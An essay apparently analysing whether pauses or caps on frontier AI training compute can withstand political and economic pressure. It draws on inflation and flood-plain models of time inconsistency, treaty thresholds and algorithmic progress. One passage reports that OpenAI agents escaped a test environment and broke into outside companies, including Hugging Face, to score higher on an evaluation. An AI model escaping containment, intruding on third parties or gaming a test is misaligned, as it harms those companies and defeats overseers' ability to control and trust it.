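# Can pauses on frontier AI compute growth survive pressure to reverse them?

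## What a compute pause is and who would want it lifted

A compute pause is a temporary halt to some use or expansion of the computing power behind the most capable AI systems. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed many versions since 2023. Some would stop the largest training runs, and others would stop the construction of data centers. Related proposals would cap computing power or limit how fast it grows. Because all of these measures impose burdens from the first day and their benefit (more time to make AI systems safe, or to prepare for them) is hard to see, somebody will always have a reason to end one early.

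### Training compute and why regulators look at it

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers as they go. For a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, this takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. That number is the model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Roughly:

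training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have used more chips, better chips and longer runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026 produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 40,000 years to do that job alone, and finishing in nine months would take about 53,000 such chips. Developers can't avoid needing so many chips simply by training for longer, because Epoch AI sees economic reasons to avoid runs of more than about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

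Tens of thousands of chips working on one task need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The largest AI data centers now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. This physical footprint makes compute attractive to regulators. Research on better algorithms has no comparable footprint, so inspectors have far less to find. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, points out that the supply of advanced chips also depends on a handful of companies, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The US government has the further advantage that most compute is on its own territory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

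That leverage may be shrinking. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. By the arithmetic above, a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs only about 10,600 chips for nine months. On LessWrong, backslashN called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

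### What a limit can cover, and how tightly

A limit on training runs restricts what developers may train. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A limit on data center construction, such as the moratoria debated in US states, applies to builders and the officials who issue permits, but leaves existing sites running. A limit on chips restricts what manufacturers may make or sell, or where exporters may ship chips. Limits on construction and chips affect much more than frontier training, since Epoch AI has found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs. They also restrict inference, the running of finished models to answer requests.

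Any of these can be a halt, which stops the activity, or a cap, which sets a ceiling that may rise over time. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would halt further AI progress, with the United States and China both taking part. OpenAI itself suggested a cap before the 2023 letter, saying that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast their compute grows.

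Pacing means slowing the advance of frontier capabilities without stopping it, and it need not involve compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Labs would cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to write code or solve science problems.

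### What counts as survival

A limit survives if it stays in force and binding until its stated condition is met or it achieves its stated purpose. It is in force while it remains law or company policy, and binding if somebody would train, build or sell more without it. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP per training run, twenty times the largest known run, could be in force today without binding anybody.

On this definition a pause that ends can still have survived. If labs halt training in order to agree on safety protocols, adopt the protocols and then resume, that is a planned ending. There are three ways to end too early:

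- Reversal: a new legislature repeals a data center moratorium halfway through its term.
- Lapse: a two-year halt on large training runs expires without a vote to renew it, although nobody has finished the safety tests that were its purpose.
- Erosion: a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP stays on the books while developers learn to build, below it, the very models its drafters feared.

A pause can reach its expiry date before it has achieved its purpose, so a lapse is not always a planned ending. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months to write shared safety protocols, and six months could easily have passed without the protocols being finished. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a critique from that spring, predicted that people would then disagree over whether to extend the pause, lift it or adopt different rules. The Statement on Superintelligence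 of September 2025, which the Future of Life Institute lists with 134,015 signatures, avoids this problem by setting no end date. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that doing so will be safe.

A pause can also survive in this sense without being good policy, because a badly chosen condition for lifting it can keep it in place long after it has stopped doing any good. Waiting has its own risks, which is why Carlsmith criticizes advocates who would lift a pause only on something like a formal proof of safety.

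### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The demand for limits began mostly outside the AI companies. The 2023 letter, which has 31,810 signatures, called for a public, verifiable pause by all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No leading lab stopped. The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market.

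By the summer of 2026, the companies' own staff were asking for something related. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces this to a series of disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and, by Axios's account, called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on an evaluation. The campaign group ControlAI read Anthropic's June statement differently, in a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause". Amadori, who mentions the post in *Alex Amadori's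 Shortform*, argues that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI and not only its deployment.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, believe that AI may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is that the US government support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A day later, Zvi counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text as companies. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman),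 along with Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google.

The AI workers wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The think tank IFP complained that "pacing" could describe many policies and offered a conditional definition. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Under that definition, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now.

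### Who gains from lifting a pause, and who from keeping it

Developers would feel a binding limit first, because they would keep paying for chips and data centers even if they could not train on them. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors have even more at stake. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market and a record one-third of American wealth now depend on AI. Chip makers and builders rely on capital spending that is approaching $1 trillion a year. Customers would wait longer for better models, but the effect on them would depend on the type of limit. A halt on training would leave existing models in service and may free chips to run them, while a halt on data centers would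 restrict the supply of compute for everyone. Governments that fear a rival, above all the US government with respect to China, would face pressure to lift any limit the rival did not share.

The gains from keeping a pause are spread more thinly than the gains from lifting it. A pause benefits anyone who would be harmed by a serious accident or misuse of AI, including people not yet born, but few of them will ever lobby for it. Safety researchers and outside evaluators gain time. People who live near planned data centers may get less noise or cheaper power, whatever they think about AI.

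Some companies could profit from a limit too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei is calling for a slowdown while his company is winning the race and preparing to go public. Freezing the current ranking would suit the leader, while holding back only the frontier would give the companies behind it time to catch up. This commercial support is real, but it would probably end once the limit stopped benefiting the companies that backed it.

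### Whether a pause is feasible or desirable

Amodei is the most prominent opponent of a pause among those who want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be developed safely. The same essay argues for speed limits and sets out voluntary steps, including a delay to Anthropic's next large training run. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), explains why slowing down makes sense now when it "made little sense" in 2023. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them in the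 extra time. With current models, Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Some of the objections in Brookings' 2023 critique of a US government moratorium hold up better today than others. The critique argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect because computing power is readily accessible. That is much less true of a training run that needs tens of thousands of specialized chips. It also doubted that any US body had clear legal authority to impose a halt. In 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, as Nolan reports, but that concerned access to finished models and left open whether the government has authority to halt training. The worry about where to draw the line looks stronger now than in 2023. Brookings asked what would happen if new techniques made powerful AI possible with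 less training, and McCandlish's figures suggest that this has begun. The remaining objections, about delayed benefits and rivals abroad, are close to Amodei's.

Carlsmith defends the opposite view, that restraint is feasible with enough political will, and expects that will to change as AI disrupts more of people's lives. Carlsmith also disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build superintelligence. If one expects the other to rush, it has reason to rush too, because the risk of extinction is 60% if its rival gets there first and 50% if it gets there first itself. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and breaking ranks would raise it to 50%, so a country that expects its rival to hold back has good reason to do the same. Both outcomes are stable,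 and which one occurs depends on what each country expects of the other. The example only works if both governments believe in the danger, and Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't may rush regardless.

To judge whether a pause is desirable, Carlsmith compares the harms and benefits of a year's delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, concludes that a delay of more than a few years would not be worthwhile.

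Carlsmith's endorsement comes with serious reservations. International restraint could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or give authoritarian states an advantage. It could also create an overhang, a stock of unused progress that arrives all at once when the limit ends. Carlsmith thinks a compute-based regime could hold for at least a few years, but hidden work on algorithms is so hard to police that Carlsmith doubts the regime could last for decades.

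Carlsmith and Amodei are closer in practice than their wording suggests. Carlsmith prefers repeated safety checks at each new level of capability to one long stop, which is similar to what Amodei calls pacing. They differ more on how hopeful to be about cooperation with rival states. Amodei's speed limits would have to withstand the same pressure from investors and the same fear of China as an outright halt.

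## Working out why a promised pause gets broken

A government can sincerely promise a pause and later break that promise, even if its goals haven't changed. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. For example, lawmakers might announce a two-year halt on large training runs so that developers move staff and chips into safety work. A year later, with that done, much of the benefit is secure and an early restart looks attractive to lawmakers. Developers who expect this have less reason to move staff or chips in the first place.

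### Flood plains and patents

The economists Kydland and Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They imagine a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Once houses stand there, however, the best course is to pay for dams and levees. The government could announce that it will never do so, and people who believed it would live elsewhere. But anyone can work out that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so people build them and the army's engineers follow with the levees. Each decision makes sense given the ones before it, but the result is worse than if a law had kept the flood plain empty.

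Patents create the same temptation. Once an inventor has a new product, society would gain from canceling the patent and letting everyone copy it. Hardly anyone proposes this, because it would obviously discourage future invention. Instead, lawmakers fix the length of a patent in advance. Harm can also come before a promise is broken, if people expect it to be. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that oil companies were already holding back investment in new sources because they expected price controls.

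Kydland and Prescott call a plan consistent if the policy in each period is the best one available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later policymakers will choose in the same way. Such a plan is usually worse than the best possible plan because it ignores how people's expectations of future policy affect what they do today. By the time officials set that policy, people have already acted, so officials have no reason to take the effect into account. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even when policymakers consider the whole future and everyone agrees on a fixed goal.

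Real flood plains behave much like the imaginary one. Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Private investment and government protection*, report that investment soared in Missouri's Chesterfield Valley after the authorities raised its levee to withstand a 500-year flood. Around Sacramento, developers kept building homes on poorly protected land before California's members of Congress obtained $39 million in 2005 to protect it better. In Jakarta, the government has proposed a sea wall. Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, finds that such protection limits migration inland even over the long run.

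In a compute pause, idle chips and half-built data centers are like the houses, and lifting the pause is like building the levee. Once firms own capacity that earns little until the pause ends, keeping the pause costs more than it did when it was announced.

### How much a reputation can enforce

The flood plain example leaves open whether fear of losing the public's trust could outweigh the temptation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked this out for inflation. In each period their policymaker tries to minimize

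loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures the harm from inflation, and b measures the gain from unexpected inflation, for example through lower unemployment. A negative loss is a net gain.

Suppose first that the policymaker has made no promise and does what is best at the time, which economists call discretion. Expectations are already fixed, so raising inflation slightly adds to the loss at rate aπ and reduces it at rate b. The policymaker stops where the two are equal, at π = b/a. But the public can do the same calculation and will expect b/a. Nobody is surprised, so the second term disappears and the country gets high inflation with no benefit, for a loss of (a/2)(b/a)², or b²/2a.

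If the policymaker is certain to keep a promise of zero inflation, the loss is zero. But once people expect zero inflation, the policymaker would reduce the loss further by choosing inflation of b/a. The inflation adds b²/2a to the loss and the surprise subtracts b²/a, which leaves a loss of −b²/2a.

| What the policymaker does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss | Loss if a = 1, b = 4 |
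|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a trusted promise of zero | 0 | b/a | −b²/2a | −8 |
| Keeps the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no promise | b/a | b/a | b²/2a | 8 |

The temptation to cheat is b²/2a, the amount the policymaker gains by breaking the promise instead of keeping it. To see whether reputation could offset this, Barro and Gordon assume that a policymaker who cheats loses the public's trust for one period. The public expects b/a in that period and then believes the promise again. The resulting loss is b²/2a, but it comes a period later, and the policymaker counts future losses at only a fraction q of present ones (the discount factor). The penalty is therefore q × b²/2a. Since q is less than 1, the penalty is always smaller than the temptation, and the promise of zero fails.

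A less ambitious promise can hold. If the policymaker promises some positive rate π, there is less to gain from cheating and also less trust to lose:

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

penalty = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

The lowest rate that reputation can sustain is the one at which these are equal. Dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − π) leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π), and so

lowest sustainable π = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

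The policymaker can credibly promise to hold inflation to about 5% of its level under discretion when q is 0.9, but only to a third of that level when q is 0.5.

These results depend on the loss function and on how long the public distrusts a government that breaks its promise. Barro and Gordon note that with a different loss function even a promise of zero might be enforceable. Longer distrust also makes promises easier to enforce. If the public never forgave a broken promise, the penalty would add up to b²/2a × q/(1 − q), and a promise of zero would hold whenever q was at least 0.5. But Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to determine how long distrust would last.

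### From inflation to compute

For a pause, π can stand for how far officials let training compute grow past the limit, and πᵉ for how much of that growth firms expect. The harm from that growth is a, and b is what officials gain by allowing more of it than firms expected. That gain might be a burst of investment and better models after developers have already put resources into safety. The discount factor q is how much the next period matters to whoever is deciding now.

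Short terms of office make q small. If one period is one term, an official who values the next term at 95% of this one but has only an even chance of still being in office has a q of 0.475. That official's reputation can, at best, hold growth to about 36% of what it would be without a promise. For an official who was certain to stay, the figure would be under 3%. Even permanent distrust wouldn't make a full halt credible for the official with an even chance of staying, because 0.475 is below the 0.5 needed.

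The timing makes this worse, since a pause causes losses at once and its benefit may be preventing an accident ten years later. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009), in *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, describe the same mismatch between electoral cycles of a few years and an energy transition that will probably take more than half a century. They compare the problem to keeping up an exercise program. Someone can be right that the program is worth doing and that skipping one session would hardly matter. An exemption for one training run is easy to defend in the same way, but enough exemptions would erode the pause.

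This suggests that a modest limit might outlast a complete halt, which would favor pacing. Hovi and colleagues see a similar trade-off in climate policy. A government that interprets its goal more leniently is more credible, but also more likely to end up with the dangerous warming it meant to avoid. So the greater durability of a modest limit is only useful if slower growth is safe enough.

A fixed end date causes a further problem. Barro and Gordon point out that their mechanism can't work if everyone knows when the game ends. In the last period the policymaker has no future trust to lose, so it breaks its promise. Because everyone expects this, the threat of losing trust can't deter cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In theory, a two-year pause with a fixed expiry date has this weakness. I think the problem is less severe in practice,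 since the same government will go on regulating the same firms and will want them to believe its other promises.

The analogy with inflation is weakest on the role of surprise. In Barro and Gordon's model, inflation brings a benefit only when it is unexpected. Lifting a pause can bring a benefit even when everybody expected it, and the benefit may be larger in that case because firms will have chips ready. In this respect a pause is closer to the flood plain example.

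### How expecting a reversal can cause one

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose it costs a firm $30 million to stockpile a block of capacity, keeping it idle but ready throughout a pause, and that having it ready is worth $100 million if the pause ends early. If the firm thinks the chance of an early end is p, stockpiling is worth p × $100 million on average. The firm will stockpile if p is above 0.3, because the average value is then more than the $30 million cost.

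The stockpiles then raise the chance of reversal, because the firms that own them and the banks that financed them now have a reason to lobby for it. Say the chance is 0.2 if no firm stockpiles and rises evenly to 0.6 if all of them do. If firms expect 0.2, none of them stockpiles, and if they expect 0.6, they all do, so either expectation turns out to be correct. The tipping point comes when a quarter of firms are stockpiling, since the chance has then reached 0.3 and any further increase gives the rest a reason to join. Two governments with identical laws, goals and evidence could therefore end up with very different pauses because firms started with different expectations.

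A charge on idle capacity could rule out the bad outcome. If it raised the cost of waiting above $60 million, even a 0.6 chance of reversal wouldn't justify a stockpile. A pause that covers only training could have the opposite effect, because a firm can use its chips for inference while it waits. If its net cost falls to $10 million, it will stockpile whenever p is above 0.1. Since p is never below 0.2 in this example, only the bad outcome is left.

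Biais and Landier (2025), in *Emission caps and investment in green technologies*, analyze a close parallel. Firms first decide whether to invest in clean technology, and the government then decides whether to cap emissions. Early investment makes later investment cheaper for everyone. If firms expect a cap, they invest enough to make it affordable and the government imposes it, but if they expect no cap, they invest little and the government gives up. In the paper's numerical example, 20% of firms are clean at the start, and the government goes ahead only if about another 28% invest early. They see the same pattern in the European Union's plan to ban new combustion-engine cars from 2035. Few carmakers invested enough to prepare, the ban became very costly to carry out, and the EU began weakening it.

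The feedback can also run the other way. Biais and Landier consider a case where damage rises steeply as emissions accumulate, so low investment leaves enough pollution to make the government more willing to impose a cap. Similarly, a large stockpile of chips would add to the overhang, which might lead a cautious government to keep the pause in place. Biais and Landier find the self-reinforcing version more plausible for climate policy. It is probably more plausible for a pause too, because the owners of idle chips lose money every month, while the danger of a sudden jump is only a forecast.

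The form of the limit may also matter. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, finds that several investment outcomes are possible when firms expect direct regulation, and that market-based policies remove this uncertainty. That would favor a cap with tradable training allowances. But such a cap might not remove the uncertainty, because in Biais and Landier's model both outcomes can persist even when the government is certain to levy a carbon tax.

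### Four causes that need different remedies

In Kydland and Prescott's sense, time inconsistency occurs only when a government's goals stay the same but its incentives change because other people have acted. People also use the term loosely for any policy that doesn't last. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) gives a clear example of the stricter sense. A government sets a high carbon tax to get firms to invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, it is tempted to cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes.

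The remedies for this are commitment devices, which make going back hard or impossible. Hovi and colleagues suggest removing the option to retreat, as a general does by burning bridges, or tying policymakers to a fixed rule. Hepburn and colleagues borrow from monetary policy, where the economist Kenneth Rogoff had proposed delegating decisions to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Hovi and colleagues also mention "rational ignorance", which means deliberately not looking into tempting alternatives. That would be a bad choice for an AI pause, whose whole point may be to learn more about the danger.

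A new government may never have wanted the pause, and its reputation is separate from its predecessor's. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026), a review of 72 articles, describes a model by Johannes Urpelainen in which "green" and "brown" governments alternate. A green government that expects to lose office adopts stronger policies than one that expects to stay, but it still can't bind its successors in the very long run. Supporters of a pause may likewise be tempted to pass the strictest possible law just before an election. Making the law harder to repeal would help it last, and so would winning over the opposition beforehand. But binding a successor, unlike binding only oneself, is open to a democratic objection, since voters may have elected the new government because they wanted the pause lifted.

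Organized lobbying can end a pause without a change of government, partly because the costs of a pause are concentrated and its benefits are thinly spread. Hovi and colleagues also point out that a broad target often has more support than the specific steps needed to reach it. A legislature might therefore keep endorsing safe AI while it exempts one data center after another. Sprinz and Tørstad cite evidence that most lobbying against climate policy in the United States comes from firms outside the highest-emitting industries, which are affected through their links to suppliers and customers. If AI is similar, opposition from utilities, builders and business customers could matter as much as opposition from the labs. Compensation may reduce this opposition, and so may designing the pause to give some firms a reason to want it kept.

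Research on lobbying also gives a reason to doubt that a modest limit would last. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a model by Matthias Kalkuhl and colleagues in which pressure from fossil fuel companies leaves only two stable policies, a carbon tax of zero or one high enough to end fossil investment. In the model, businesses expect the government to abandon any tax in between. A limit that lets compute grow slowly but steadily could have the same weakness, because it keeps the firms that would profit from faster growth in business. Barro and Gordon's result supports a modest limit, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how much capacity the limit leaves its opponents.

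New evidence is the one cause that shouldn't count as a failure. If researchers show that a feared behavior doesn't occur, or find a reliable way to control it, a pause adopted because of that behavior should end. Hovi and colleagues make this exception explicitly, saying that carrying out a plan consistently over time does not rule out revising it when new information makes the original inadequate. The remedy here is to make the pause easier to lift on the right evidence, which is almost the reverse of a commitment device.

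Officials will be tempted to describe every reversal as a response to evidence. One way to check is to ask whether the same facts, known at the outset, would have stopped the government from adopting the pause. Proof that the danger was exaggerated would pass this test. Complaints about the cost of idle chips generally would not, because officials could have foreseen that cost. A rival's breakthrough is harder to classify, because it may be real evidence about whether the pause can work or a convenient excuse.

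### Weighing commitment against flexibility

In *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012) trace regulatory uncertainty to strategic interaction between government and firms, learning about costs and damage, and political volatility. These roughly match changed incentives, new evidence and new governments. They argue that commitment encourages private investment but makes it harder to respond to new information or preferences.

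A second version of Barro and Gordon's model makes it possible to compare the two. Suppose that b, the gain from surprise inflation, now varies from period to period around an average of b̄, with variance σ². The policymaker sees the current value before acting, but the public has to form its expectations earlier. The average losses are then:

- zero, under a rigid promise of no inflation;
- (b̄² − σ²)/2a, under full discretion;
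- −σ²/2a, under the ideal rule, which adjusts inflation to the current value of b.

Discretion is better than a rigid promise when the variation in circumstances (σ) is larger than the average strength of the temptation (b̄). With a = 1 and b̄ = 2, discretion has a loss of 1.5 when σ is 1, so the rigid promise is better. When σ is 3, the loss is −2.5 and discretion is better. The ideal rule does best in both cases, but in this model reputation alone can't enforce it.

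There are probably strong reasons for both flexibility and commitment in a compute pause. Flexibility matters because nobody knows how dangerous the next few generations of models will be or how quickly safety research will progress. But the sums of money at stake create pressure to end the pause early, which favors commitment. Circumstances have less time to change during a short pause, so rigidity does less harm than in a pause meant to last a decade.

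The ideal rule also has to work in both directions. It sets π = (b − b̄)/a, so inflation averages zero only because the policymaker sometimes pushes it below zero when the gain from surprise inflation is unusually small, even though this does some harm. Barro and Gordon call this biting the bullet. Officials who only loosen a limit will teach firms to expect loosening. If good safety test results can raise a compute ceiling, bad results should be able to lower it, even when that hurts.

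The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the flood example to distinguish two kinds of rule. One is the same in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", while the other sets out in advance different responses to different events. Both constrain officials, so a pause can respond to evidence without leaving its future to whoever is in office. Brunner and colleagues look for similar compromises in carbon policy, including a long-term legal framework, an independent carbon agency, and financial stakes for investors in emissions markets. The equivalent stake in a compute cap might be a tradable training allowance, whose owner would have a reason to defend the cap because the allowance would lose its value without it.

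Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because the public can easily see when a policymaker departs from one. They also suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. A similar delay before a pause began would be risky, since developers could rush through their largest training runs before the limit applied. Climate researchers call this kind of effect the Green Paradox, in which fossil fuel producers extract more before stricter rules arrive, though Sprinz and Tørstad note that limited capacity and high extraction costs often weaken it. A delay before lifting the pause makes more sense. If a decision to lift it took effect only after six months, evaluators would have time to object, and a government would gain less from lifting it just before an election. Anyone who wanted to lift the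 pause faster would then try to use the emergency exception, most likely by citing fear of a rival country.

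## Choosing what to limit and estimating how fast pressure builds

The choice of what to limit largely decides who will own idle capacity while the limit lasts, and so who will lobby to end it. It also affects how quickly the limit goes out of date, because developers learn every year to do more with the same computing power.

### Five things to limit

| Object of the limit | What inspectors must measure | How companies could evade it | Who loses revenue first |
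|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Operations in each large run | Building better models below the cap; splitting a run across small sites | Frontier developers, through delayed models |
| Share of compute spent on AI research | What every chip in a company is doing | Labeling capability research as something else; using outside compute | Few companies at first, since the freed chips can serve customers |
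| Chips | Production, sales and location | Smuggling; stockpiling before the limit starts | Chip makers and cloud providers |
| Data center power | Electrical capacity of each site | More efficient chips; many small sites; building abroad | Builders, utilities and landowners |
| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | When training ended and what the model does afterwards | Calling an upgrade too small to count; hidden use | Almost nobody directly, since customers can use the model meanwhile |

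A limit on power is probably the easiest of these to check, because large sites show up in satellite images and utility records. It is also the crudest, and a fixed limit allows more computation as chips do more work per watt.

Training compute is closer to what regulators care about, but its link to capability is weakening. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some training methods improve a model far more per operation than others, and that a finished model does better with good tools, such as web search. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* still ranks thresholds among the best available ways to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Errors in the compute measure matter less for that purpose than for a hard cap. Under a cap, a developer that finds a gap in the measure gets a better model, and its rivals have to follow.

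Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to count chips even with a waiting period. A company can get around nearly any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about, so they need a full account of which chips the company owns and how it uses them.

### Thresholds in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines limits on training, chips and research. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

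If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A group training in secret on one small cluster would therefore struggle to break the ban, at least with today's algorithms.

The ban's limit is one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest known training run, and it would have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from training R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Developers could keep selling access to existing models, which would reduce their loss of revenue. But from the first day, the draft's supporters would have to defend the large downsides that Scher and colleagues list, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the US lead, and damage to industry and financial markets.

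### How better algorithms wear down a cap

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The treaty's future would be quite different at the two ends of that range.

| If the compute needed falls each year by a factor of | 3 | 60 |
|---|---|---|
| After two years, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap matches a present-day run of | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
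| After two years, 16 unmonitored chips could match a present-day 10²⁴ FLOP run in | about 200 days | 12 hours |
| A model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP will need only 10²² after | 4.2 years | 13.5 months |

At the low rate, after two years a training run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 9 times as much compute at the start, which is still less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At the high rate, it could achieve what would have taken 3,600 times as much, which is seven times the compute used to train Grok 4.

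Progress might be slower under a pause, because these estimates come from years when labs had more and more compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on that compute. If so, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute that researchers had used to develop each one. For those that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. Even so, Barnett's analysis suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such discoveries much.

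A cap on each training run is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a company can use all its other chips for experiments. A limit on total research compute would at least slow experiments that need a lot of compute, though discoveries that need little would continue.

To keep a cap equally strict as algorithms improve, governments must either lower it or restrict algorithmic research. Lowering the cap extends it to universities and start-ups that the original rule didn't cover, and inspectors have to check ever smaller clusters. Based on the figures above, the treaty's ban threshold would have to fall to 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring now starts, within 13 months to four years.

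*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that, without a pause, the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow by more each year than the year before. A fixed cap could therefore frustrate a growing number of developers, and so gain opponents, while becoming less effective at preventing dangerous models. If the threshold instead covers all models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, the median forecast is a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

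Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. Officials might have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and some researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Enforcement would be easier because few people can currently advance the frontier. Still, a legislature willing to license large computers may not be willing to have scientists questioned about their ideas.

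### Limiting research inside the companies

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026 by a forecasting group, sets out four ways to restrict what companies do with the chips they have:

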